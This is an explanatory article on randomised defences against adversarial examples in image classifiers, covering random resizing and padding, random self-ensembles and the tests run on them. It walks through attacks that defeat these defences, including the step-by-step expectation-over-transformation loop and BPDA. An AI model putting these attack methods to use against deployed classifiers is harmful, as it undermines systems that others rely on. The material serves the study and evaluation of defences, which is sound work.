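# Randomisation as a defence against adversarial examples: random resizing and padding, random self-ensembles, and how they were tested

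## What are adversarial examples, and why might randomness stop them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network then returns a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that they could make one for every image they tried on every network they studied.

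In a randomised defence, the classifier makes some random choices each time it handles an image, so an attacker cannot know in advance exactly which computation will produce the answer. There are two main proposals. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed resizing and padding each image at random before classifying it. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) proposed adding random noise before each convolution layer of a network and averaging several of its predictions.

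Random noise is a poor way to fool a network, which is part of why adding noise looked like a plausible defence. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

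The effect of a small change to an image depends on its direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker raises each input value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each one with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Changes with random signs mostly cancel. If the weights are similar in size, the total shift from random changes grows only with the square root of n, which makes it roughly 500 times smaller for an image of this size.

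### The attacker's problem

Write x for the image, y for its true label, r for the change, and L for the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Xie and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{r} \; L(x + r,\, y;\, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r \rVert \le \epsilon,$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and a stated budget. It means little without both.

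The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Two norms matter here. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so with a budget of ε, every value in the image may change by up to ε. The l2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and it can stay small while many values change a little. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such norm perfectly measures what people see as similar.

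Papers also differ in their pixel scale, and confusing the scales gives an error of a factor of 255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers rescale that to the range 0 to 1. Xie and colleagues used l-infinity budgets of 2, 5 and 10 on the larger scale, or about 0.008, 0.020 and 0.039 on the smaller one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used a budget of 0.031 for most of their tests, which is about 8 on the larger scale.

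Reported l2 distances can also be hard to compare, because some authors give the raw distance and others a root-mean-square average over the image. If every value of a 299-by-299 colour image changes by 0.031, the raw l2 distance is about 16, while the root-mean-square distance is 0.031.

### Four attacks

Nearly all tests of randomised classifiers use one of four methods, all of which rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the gradient gives whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss, and how fast.

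The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

This one-step attack takes little compute, but it is crude. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Making the budget sixteen times larger barely helped the attacker, because a single straight step follows the shape of the loss only for a short distance.

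Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points inside the budget for each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledge that the experiments cannot exclude a rare, isolated point with a far higher loss, but PGD can reasonably be treated as the standard test within a fixed budget.

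DeepFool has a different goal. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted the smallest l2 change that alters the label. If the boundary between two classes were a flat plane, the answer would be a straight line from the image to the nearest point of that plane, and a formula gives it exactly. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the change is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

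DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat and steps to where it should be. Because real boundaries curve, it repeats this until the label changes. With several classes, it steps towards the nearest boundary. At the end it lengthens the whole change by 2% to push the image across. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average change was 0.19% of the image's l2 norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. Part of that gap comes from measuring in l2, since FGSM changes every pixel by as much as its l-infinity limit allows, which produces a large l2 distance.

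The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small change, with a more patient search. It minimises

$$\lVert r \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + r),$$

where f measures how far the classifier is from making the desired mistake. In the untargeted version, where any wrong label will do, f is the score of the true class minus the best score among the others, and it stops falling once the wrong class leads by a margin κ. A change of variables keeps every pixel within its legal range.

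The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small. In Carlini and Wagner's trial on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. They therefore search for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each. A tester who fixes c in advance can adjust the strength of the attack, but sets no upper limit on the size of the resulting change.

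| Attack | Gradient steps | Norm in most of these tests | What it does with distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One | l-infinity | Spends a fixed budget in full |
| PGD | Many | l-infinity | Searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget |
| DeepFool | Several | l2 | Seeks the smallest change that flips the label |
| Carlini-Wagner | Thousands | l2 | Seeks a small change that succeeds, traded off through c |

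*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) makes the same distinction between attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation and attacks that treat it as a constraint. The difference matters a lot for a randomised defence, because an attack that minimises distortion stops just past the decision boundary, where a small random change to the image may be enough to move it back. An attack with a distortion budget keeps pushing the image further past the boundary for as long as the budget allows.

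Xie and colleagues tested FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. FGSM takes a single step and uses its full perturbation budget, while the other two are iterative and minimise distortion. If the iterative attacks fail against a randomised classifier, these tests can't show whether the cause is iteration or stopping so close to the decision boundary. Testing PGD, which is iterative and has a budget, would help separate the two explanations, as would testing Carlini-Wagner with a large confidence margin κ.

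### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. For randomised classifiers, Athalye and colleagues specify that the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the values the classifier will draw. Here, a draw means one sample of all the random choices behind one prediction. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights, and must either query the model or build adversarial examples on another model and hope they also fool the target.

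Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one small digit classifier and tested them on another of a different size, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Gaussian noise of greater magnitude caused it no errors. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on one-step adversarial images built on its successor, Inception v4, and measured an error rate of 43.8%. Images built on Inception v3 itself raised the error to 69.6%. The network already misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the transferred images added a bit under half as many errors as those built on Inception v3. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites later work linking transfer to model complexity and to the alignment of perturbations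 with a model's weights.

When a classifier is randomised, transfer matters even for a white-box attacker. Each random draw in effect gives a slightly different classifier, so an adversarial example made under one draw still has to work under the next.

### Adversarial training and the gap it left

Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly, is the main alternative to randomisation and is often combined with it. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control that replaced the adversarial changes with random noise of the same maximum size, the error stayed between 86% and 90%. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its usual form, in which an inner search finds the worst permitted change to each training image and an outer search adjusts the weights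 to counter it. With PGD as the inner search, their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against transferred attacks.

PGD is expensive to run at every training step, and on ImageNet researchers at first made do with one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network that scored 73.9% against a one-step attack with a budget of 16 levels. Against an iterative attack with the same budget it scored 1.5%. Tramèr and colleagues found out why the one-step figure had looked so good. Training had bent the loss sharply around each image, so that a single gradient pointed in a poor direction while the adversarial examples stayed where they were. A small random step before taking the gradient was enough to escape the bend. (Here it was the attacker who profited from randomness.)

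Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. Networks trained this way strongly resisted transferred attacks, and one won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Defending against iterative white-box attacks remained an open problem.

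### The case for randomness in 2017

Xie and colleagues reasoned that an iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to the parameters of one network, which should make the perturbation fragile. If the image is resized slightly or shifted in its frame, the perturbation's fine structure no longer lines up with the network. When the resizing and shifting are random, even a white-box attacker cannot prepare for them, because the attacker must commit to an image before the classifier chooses the size and position. One-step attacks transfer better, but adversarial training already dealt with those, so combining it with randomisation should cover both kinds of attack.

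There was some evidence for the premise. Kurakin and colleagues had found that multi-step attacks transfer "somewhat" less well than one-step attacks, but they were comparing separately trained networks, not one network given the same image at slightly different positions. Not knowing the random draw also does little to hinder an attacker if a single perturbation works for most draws, and an attacker who knows the distribution can search for one.

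Liu and colleagues argued that noise inside the network would "perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks". They expected averaging over several draws of the noise to recover the accuracy lost to it, and to provide the robustness already seen in ensembles of separate models while storing only one model.

These arguments conflate three effects that need different tests. One is that randomness might spoil the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as sitting in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. If the pockets are small, a random displacement should usually move the image out of them. The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues is less encouraging, because zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any set of weights, so on average it leaves the perturbation's effect unchanged. If the defence works by spoiling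 the perturbation, one that survives most random draws will defeat it.

Randomness might instead spoil the attacker's gradient. If an attacker computes only one gradient per step, each gradient reflects a single random draw, and the steps may not move in a consistent direction. Athalye and colleagues class this as a form of obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that a defence makes useless to standard attacks. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can search for them again by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

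The remaining possibility is that averaging produces a better classifier. The average of many noisy predictions depends on a whole neighbourhood of the image, so correct predictions nearby can outweigh errors in a small region. This benefit remains even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. But averaging more draws also makes the classifier's answer vary less between runs, and with enough draws the attacker effectively faces a fixed classifier.

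## How does random resizing and padding work, and how did it do in its authors' tests?

Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding method adds two layers in front of an existing classifier without changing the classifier itself. The layers randomly vary the size and position of each image before it reaches the classifier, and they have no weights to train.

### One image through the two layers

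The Inception networks have an input size of 299 by 299 pixels. Given a colour photograph of that size, the first layer picks a whole number r at random from 299 to 330 and resizes the photograph to r by r pixels, which enlarges it by about 10% at most. The second layer places the result at a random position inside a frame of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the rest with zeros. The network then classifies the frame.

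Suppose the first layer picks 315. That leaves 16 spare pixels in each direction, so the left margin can be anything from 0 to 16 pixels wide, and so can the top margin. The right and bottom margins take whatever remains. With 17 choices for each, there are 17² = 289 possible positions. In general a photograph of size r has (331 − r + 1)² positions, and adding these up over all the sizes gives

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (331 - r + 1)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 12{,}528.$$

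Xie and colleagues call each combination of a size and a position a pattern. The 12,528 patterns are not equally likely. If the first layer picks all 32 sizes equally often, each of the four possible positions for a 330-pixel photograph comes up about once in 128 draws, compared with about once in 35,000 for each of the 1,089 positions for a 299-pixel photograph. Half of all draws use one of the 1,784 patterns with a size of 315 pixels or more. Many patterns are also nearly identical, only one pixel apart.

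The method needs no retraining and adds very little computation. A convolution layer slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it can process a 331-pixel frame as readily as a 299-pixel photograph. Xie and colleagues say in their slides on the method that networks trained on ImageNet also tolerate some change of scale and padding already. They tried shrinking the photograph to between 267 and 298 pixels and padding it back to 299, with the same number of patterns. This protected slightly less well, which they attributed to the detail lost in shrinking.

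### How the authors set up the tests

Xie and colleagues used four networks: Inception-v3, a 101-layer ResNet-v2, Inception-ResNet-v2, and a copy of Inception-ResNet-v2 that had been through ensemble adversarial training. They chose 5,000 ImageNet photographs at random from those that all four networks classify correctly, so every network scores 100% on the clean images without the extra layers. The accuracies in these tests would be lower over ImageNet as a whole. Tramèr and colleagues measured a 20.2% error rate on clean images for the adversarially trained network.

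With the layers in place, clean accuracy was 97.3% for Inception-v3 and between 98.3% and 99.3% for the other three. A defended network's answer can change from one random draw to the next, so the authors ran each network three times and averaged the results. A score of 97% means a single draw gives the right label 97% of the time, averaged over the images.

Each test used two versions of the same network, with identical weights. The attacker made adversarial examples on a target model, which had no randomness. The authors then fed those examples to the defence model, which draws a new random resizing and padding pattern for each image. If accuracy is low on the target model but high on the defence model, the attack worked on the model it was optimised against, but its examples did not carry over to the patterns the defence model drew.

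The authors considered three attack scenarios, which differ only in the model the attacker targets. In the vanilla attack, the attacker does not know about the layers and targets the network without them. In the single-pattern attack, the attacker knows about the layers and targets the network with one fixed pattern, which keeps the photograph at its original size and centres it with 16 zeros on every side.

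In the ensemble-pattern attack, the attacker looks for one image that fools the network under all 21 fixed patterns. The photograph is resized to 299, 307, 315 or 323 pixels and placed in one of the four corners or the centre of the frame, which makes 20 patterns. At 331 pixels it fills the frame, which adds one more. This attack takes much more computation, so the authors ran it on only 500 of the photographs. With a sample that small, an accuracy near 63% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

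### Results in the three scenarios

The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3 and of the adversarially trained network. The number after FGSM is the budget on the 0-to-255 scale. The "no layers" column gives the bare network's accuracy on the vanilla examples, and the other three columns give the defence model's accuracy.

| Network | Attack | No layers | Vanilla | Single-pattern | Ensemble-pattern |
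|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | FGSM-2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| | FGSM-5 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| | FGSM-10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| | DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Adversarially trained | FGSM-2 | 84.4% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| | FGSM-5 | 87.4% | 94.5% | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| | FGSM-10 | 90.2% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
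| | DeepFool | 0.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

The iterative attacks rarely succeeded in the first two scenarios. Carlini-Wagner examples fooled the bare Inception-v3 every time, but with the layers added, the network classified 96.9% of them correctly, close to its 97.3% on clean images. It did slightly better on DeepFool examples than on clean images, which the paper does not explain. Knowing about the layers did not help the attacker in the single-pattern scenario, because an example optimised for the centred pattern had almost no effect under the patterns that the defence model drew.

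FGSM examples carried over much better. The layers raised Inception-v3's accuracy from 33.2% to 65.1% against the smallest budget, but only from 33.0% to 52.4% against the largest. In the ensemble-pattern scenario, where the attacker computed FGSM's single gradient step over 21 patterns, the gain disappeared. The defended network scored 32.8% under FGSM-10, the same as the undefended network to within sampling error. It still classified about a third of the images correctly because FGSM is a crude attack, which also fails on about a third of them when there is no defence.

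In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, Xie and colleagues describe the method as "very effective at defending against both single-step and iterative attacks". On Inception-v3, however, it is only partly effective against single-step attacks when the attacker ignores the resizing and padding layers, and barely effective when the attacker plans for them.

The adversarially trained network scores much higher against FGSM, mostly because of its training. It scores between 84.4% and 90.2% without the randomisation layers, which add 4 to 11 points in the vanilla scenario. FGSM is also a poor test of this network, because Tramèr and colleagues found it vulnerable when the attacker takes a small random step first. On an Inception-v3 with ordinary adversarial training, that step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, and they found similar rates for their ensemble-trained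 networks. Xie and colleagues did not include this attack in their tests.

Adversarial training alone does not protect against the Carlini-Wagner attack, since the adversarially trained network scores 0.9% without the randomisation layers. Combining it with the layers still seems to help. In the ensemble-pattern scenario, the adversarially trained network with the layers scored 86.1%, while the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 with the same layers scored 68.3%.

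In an appendix, Xie and colleagues averaged the adversarially trained network's predictions over up to 30 randomly drawn patterns. In the ensemble-pattern scenario, this raised accuracy against the iterative attacks but did almost nothing against FGSM. Averaging can correct the prediction when an example fools the network under only a minority of patterns, but not when it fools the network under nearly all of them.

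### Changes of one pixel

With thousands of possible patterns, it is hard to tell whether the protection comes from the resizing, the padding or the number of patterns. The researchers therefore ran two tests on the same 500 photographs with far fewer patterns.

For the padding test, the authors resized each photograph to 330 pixels and padded it to 331, which leaves four possible positions. The attacker optimised for three of them (top left, top right and bottom left), and the authors tested the result at the bottom right. Under Carlini-Wagner, Inception-v3 scored 0.8% at the three attacked positions and 70.2% at the fourth. Under DeepFool, it scored 97.2% at the fourth. FGSM-10 remained almost as effective at the fourth position, where the model scored 38.8%, compared with 34.5% at the attacked positions.

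For the resizing test, the attacker worked on the photograph at 330 pixels and the defence model enlarged it to 331. This one-pixel change raised Inception-v3's accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8% under Carlini-Wagner and from 36.4% to 51.0% under FGSM-10. The attacker had only one pattern to learn from in this test, compared with three in the padding test, so resizing's apparent advantage over shifting does not come from a fair comparison.

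These results are good evidence for the paper's premise that iterative perturbations depend on exact alignment with the network. A shift too small for a person to notice undid most of them. Near-duplicate patterns therefore don't act as duplicates against a Carlini-Wagner example, so the large pattern count is less inflated than it looks.

Nothing in either test was random, so the results are not evidence that randomness protects the network. The defence model used one fixed pattern, which the authors had deliberately left out of the attack. An attacker who knew the method would have included it. The authors did not run an attack on all four positions, but the search had already succeeded against three together in more than 99% of cases, so there is little reason to think that a fourth would have stopped it.

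The same limit applies to all the transfer figures. They measure how specialised a perturbation becomes when an attacker optimises it for particular patterns. They don't measure whether a different perturbation would work under almost all patterns.

### Changes of colour

Another appendix helps to separate misalignment from plain fragility. Xie and colleagues replaced the resizing and padding with a random change of brightness, saturation, contrast or hue, using the same ranges as in the networks' original training. They tested these only in the vanilla scenario. For Inception-v3 the results were:

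| Random change | Clean images | FGSM-10 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brightness | 99.6% | 33.2% | 79.4% | 34.5% |
| Saturation | 99.6% | 33.5% | 82.6% | 39.2% |
| Contrast | 99.5% | 34.4% | 90.4% | 56.8% |
| Hue | 99.4% | 36.4% | 95.0% | 72.1% |
| Resizing and padding | 97.3% | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |

Colour changes protected much less than resizing and padding, and gave almost no protection against FGSM-10. Adding one of them to resizing and padding improved the defence only slightly. The authors' slides report the same for small random noise, image filtering and JPEG compression.

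Changing the brightness restored the correct label for 79.4% of the DeepFool images, even though it adds the same amount to every pixel and so, apart from any clipping at the ends of the pixel range, leaves the perturbation intact and aligned. DeepFool's images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance seems to push them back, so the 98.3% for resizing and padding is weak evidence that this method in particular helps. The Carlini-Wagner results are more informative, because changing the brightness corrected about a third of those images while resizing and padding corrected nearly all of them. Moving the pixels therefore has some effect beyond that of changing their brightness.

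The paper gives no perturbation sizes for DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, and no value for the confidence margin κ, so readers cannot separate the effect of iteration from the effect of small perturbations.

An earlier experiment suggests that how easily an adversarial example is undone depends a good deal on the size of its perturbation. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the photographs. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, printing and photographing undid 12.5% of the successful FGSM examples and 40.4% of those from an iterative version of FGSM. With a limit of 2 levels, the figures were 61.1% and 71.7%. The iterative examples were more fragile at both limits, but most of the FGSM examples also failed at the smaller one. Each test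 used only about a hundred images, so the differences are approximate.

### Attacking every pattern

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest attacker would take all possible patterns into account. They did not test such an attack because they considered it "computationally impossible". In their view, fooling the network under all 12,528 patterns at once would take extremely long, and the search might never converge.

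Expectation over transformation does not require a gradient for every pattern, since a few patterns, drawn afresh at each step, give a usable estimate of the average gradient. Computing a gradient for every pattern at each step of a 10,000-step Carlini-Wagner search would take about 125 million gradients for a single image. Nothing in the two layers prevents an attacker from using the estimate instead. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes random resizing and padding as differentiable, which means that gradients pass through them, and builds both operations into its attack.

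The ensemble-pattern results already suggested this. The 21 patterns make up less than 0.2% of the total, and one of them uses size 331, which the defence never draws. Optimising for them still cut Inception-v3's accuracy under Carlini-Wagner from 97.4% to 62.9% on patterns that were nearly all not used in the optimisation. Accuracy on the 21 patterns themselves fell to 0.6%, so the search had no visible trouble converging.

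The attack was limited because it used the same 21 patterns throughout, so the perturbation could overfit to them. Athalye and colleagues identified this problem, and when they optimised over the full distribution of patterns instead, Inception-v3's accuracy fell to zero.

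## How were random changes to the input defeated?

The attack that reduced this accuracy to zero was expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* in July 2017, before Xie and colleagues published random resizing and padding. Athalye and colleagues wanted to make physical objects that would keep fooling an ordinary classifier as the camera moved and the light changed, not to break a randomised classifier. An attacker can't know in advance where a camera will be or which size and position a randomised classifier will draw, so the same method works for both.

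### Averaging the gradient over draws

Let t stand for one draw, which for random resizing and padding means one size and one position, and let t(x′) be the frame that reaches the network when the attacker submits the image x′. The attacker doesn't know which t will come up but does know how likely each one is, and so tries to raise the average loss over all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(t(x'), y)\big] = \sum_i p_i \, L(t_i(x'), y).$$

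Here T is the distribution of draws and p_i is the probability of pattern i. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the probabilities do not depend on the image, so

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(t(x'), y)\big] = \sum_i p_i \, \nabla_{x'} L(t_i(x'), y) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(t(x'), y)\big].$$

The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate it from a sample of random draws. The mean gradient over k draws has no systematic error, and its random error falls as 1/√k. Each step of the attack then requires k gradients instead of one for each of the 12,528 possible resizing and padding patterns.

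The gradients have to pass back through the resizing and padding to the pixels of the original photograph. This is easy, because once the size and position are fixed, every pixel in the frame is either zero or a fixed weighted sum of pixels in the photograph. The whole attack is a short loop:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Sample k fresh draws from the defence's distribution.
3. For each draw, transform the current image, run the network on the result, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels.
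4. Average the k gradients.
5. Take a small step that raises the average loss, and move the image back inside the perturbation budget if it has left it.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer rises.

The attacker then tests the finished image on new random draws. In a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, the steps lower the loss for that label instead.

The 2017 paper already included an experiment close to random resizing and padding. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, picked a wrong label for each at random, and optimised each image to be classified as that label under random rescaling, shifting, rotation, brightness changes and Gaussian noise. They then applied 1,000 new random transformations to each finished image. Inception-v3 gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. On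 clean photographs under the same transformations, it was correct 70.0% of the time. Xie and colleagues later defended the same network using two transformations that were both included in this experiment.

The experiment measured distortion in a colour space that approximates human perception, so it did not show whether the attack would work within a small l-infinity budget. The paper also noted that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so a defender could still hope that fooling the network under every size and position would take a visible change.

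### A two-pixel example

A classifier with a two-pixel input shows how averaging helps the attacker and where it stops helping. The classifier uses pattern A or pattern B with equal probability, and it is correct when its margin is positive. If the attacker changes the two pixels by a and b, the margin is 1 − (3a − b) under pattern A and 1 − (3b − a) under pattern B. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.6.

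An attacker who considers only pattern A raises a and lowers b by the full amount. But raising either pixel lowers the average margin, so an attacker who averages first raises both.

| Attack | Change (a, b) | Margin under A | Margin under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Sign step against A alone | (0.6, −0.6) | −1.4 | 3.4 |
| Sign step against the average | (0.6, 0.6) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

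The first attack fools the classifier by a wide margin under pattern A but makes it safer under pattern B. The same thing happened on a larger scale in Xie and colleagues' single-pattern test, where examples that nearly always worked under the centred pattern almost never worked under the random ones. The second attack fools the classifier under both patterns, but only by a small margin.

Taking more steps doesn't help an attacker who uses the sign of a single draw's gradient at each step. A step against A moves the pixels by (+, −) and a step against B moves them by (−, +), so the steps cancel and a + b stays at zero. Averaging the gradients from several draws before taking the sign fixes this. With ten draws per step, the averaged gradient has the right sign for both pixels about 89% of the time, and the errors in the remaining steps are equally likely in either direction.

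The attack's success also depends on the budget. Breaking one pattern takes a change of just over 0.25 per pixel, and breaking both takes just over 0.5. At a budget of 0.4, the attacker can break either pattern but not both, so the classifier will be right on at least half of its draws whatever the attacker does. EOT finds a shared perturbation only if one exists within the budget. Experiments are needed to show whether one exists for real networks at the usual budgets.

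### The attack on random resizing and padding

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran that experiment in 2018 as part of a study of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They concluded that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only where the design of the defence hides the gradient. This is a special case of gradient masking, which also covers networks that learn misleading gradients during training. The paper distinguishes three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation in the defence has no usable derivative. Stochastic gradients vary with the classifier's random choices, so a gradient from a single draw is a poor estimate of the average. Vanishing or exploding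 gradients come from very long chains of computation. Random resizing and padding produces stochastic gradients.

They also list warning signs, including a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one. Xie and colleagues' ensemble-pattern results show this sign, since FGSM lowered Inception-v3's accuracy more than Carlini-Wagner did. It is not conclusive here, because the two attacks changed the images by different amounts.

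Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defence on 1,000 random ImageNet images, using Inception-v3 and an l-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8 levels out of 255. They chose a random wrong label for each image as the target, which is harder than causing any error, and optimised over the defence's full distribution of patterns. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong on all ten draws. The attack reached its chosen label on every image, and they report that accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

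Those two percentages come from different tests. The 32.8% is Xie and colleagues' figure for one-step, untargeted FGSM with a budget of 10 levels. The EOT attack had a smaller budget and a harder goal, so an easier setting can't explain its success. But it took many steps where FGSM took one, and the paper doesn't report an iterative attack at the same budget that used a single draw per step. The result shows that a shared perturbation exists for these images within 8 levels, but not how much of the drop came from averaging rather than from taking more steps.

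Athalye, Carlini and Wagner blamed overfitting for the weakness of the 21-pattern attack. A small training set causes the same kind of overfitting, and the usual remedy is more data, which an attacker can generate as needed by sampling more patterns. Drawing 21 new patterns at each step, instead of reusing the same 21, would require no extra gradients. After 600 steps, the search would have used 12,600 draws, slightly more than the total number of patterns.

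The search can reuse some of the same random changes from one step to the next. When Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues optimised the surface colours of three-dimensional models, each new camera angle took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of the 40 views in a batch for the next step. On average, the classifier gave the resulting objects the label the attackers had chosen in 83.4% of new views.

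Xie and colleagues had decided against attacking all resizing and padding patterns because it would take too much computation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner object in principle to limiting an attacker's computing time. They argue that a defence is no more robust than another if the same perturbation breaks both, even if it takes ten times as long to break.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did not report an attack on Xie and colleagues' strongest version, which combined the two layers with an adversarially trained network. There is some reason to expect that EOT would remove any robustness the layers added, and without them that network almost always failed against the Carlini-Wagner attack. But that attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so its success doesn't show how the network would do under a limit of 8 levels. The same study also tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans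 up images before classification, together with adversarial training, and found the combination no more robust than adversarial training alone.

### Transformations with no usable gradient

Some defenders combined randomness with operations that have no useful derivative, so that averaging alone would not be enough. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested three such randomised methods on ImageNet, among other transformations:

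- For random cropping, they cut 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarged each square to full size and averaged the predictions.
- For total variance minimisation, they discarded about half of the pixel values at random and reconstructed the smoothest image that still roughly matched the rest.
- For image quilting, they rebuilt the image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels out of a library of a million patches from clean photographs, picking at random among the ten library patches closest to each original one.

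Cropping is differentiable, but in practice total variance minimisation and quilting are not. Total variance minimisation solves an optimisation problem for every image, and quilting makes discrete choices of patches.

The attackers in these tests knew the network's weights but not that a transformation was in use, a setting that Guo and colleagues call gray-box. After retraining on transformed images, the networks scored between 30.5% and 48.4% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, and between 65.4% and 69.7% on clean images. Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was "particularly crucial" for a strong defence, because the attacker must find one change that works for a whole distribution of images. The two-pixel example supports this reasoning, since breaking both patterns takes twice the budget, but a harder search can still succeed.

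One of their own results is also evidence against crediting randomness. In a separate test, where the attacker worked on an ordinary network and the defenders used a retrained one, quilting stopped 80% to 90% of attacks. Quilting always used the single closest patch in that test, so it involved no random choice.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that contain operations without a usable derivative. A neural network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradients in a backward pass. BPDA runs the real defence in the forward pass, but replaces those operations in the backward pass with similar ones that have derivatives.

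Rounding is a simple case. Guo and colleagues also tried reducing each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible levels. The graph of this function is a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at every jump, so the true gradient doesn't show an attacker how to change the input. Overall, though, the staircase rises at about the same rate as a straight line with slope 1, so an attacker can use that slope instead.

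The same substitution works for any preprocessing g that returns something close to its input, as a defence must if the network is still to recognise the image. If g(x) ≈ x, its derivative is roughly that of the identity function, and for a network f,

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

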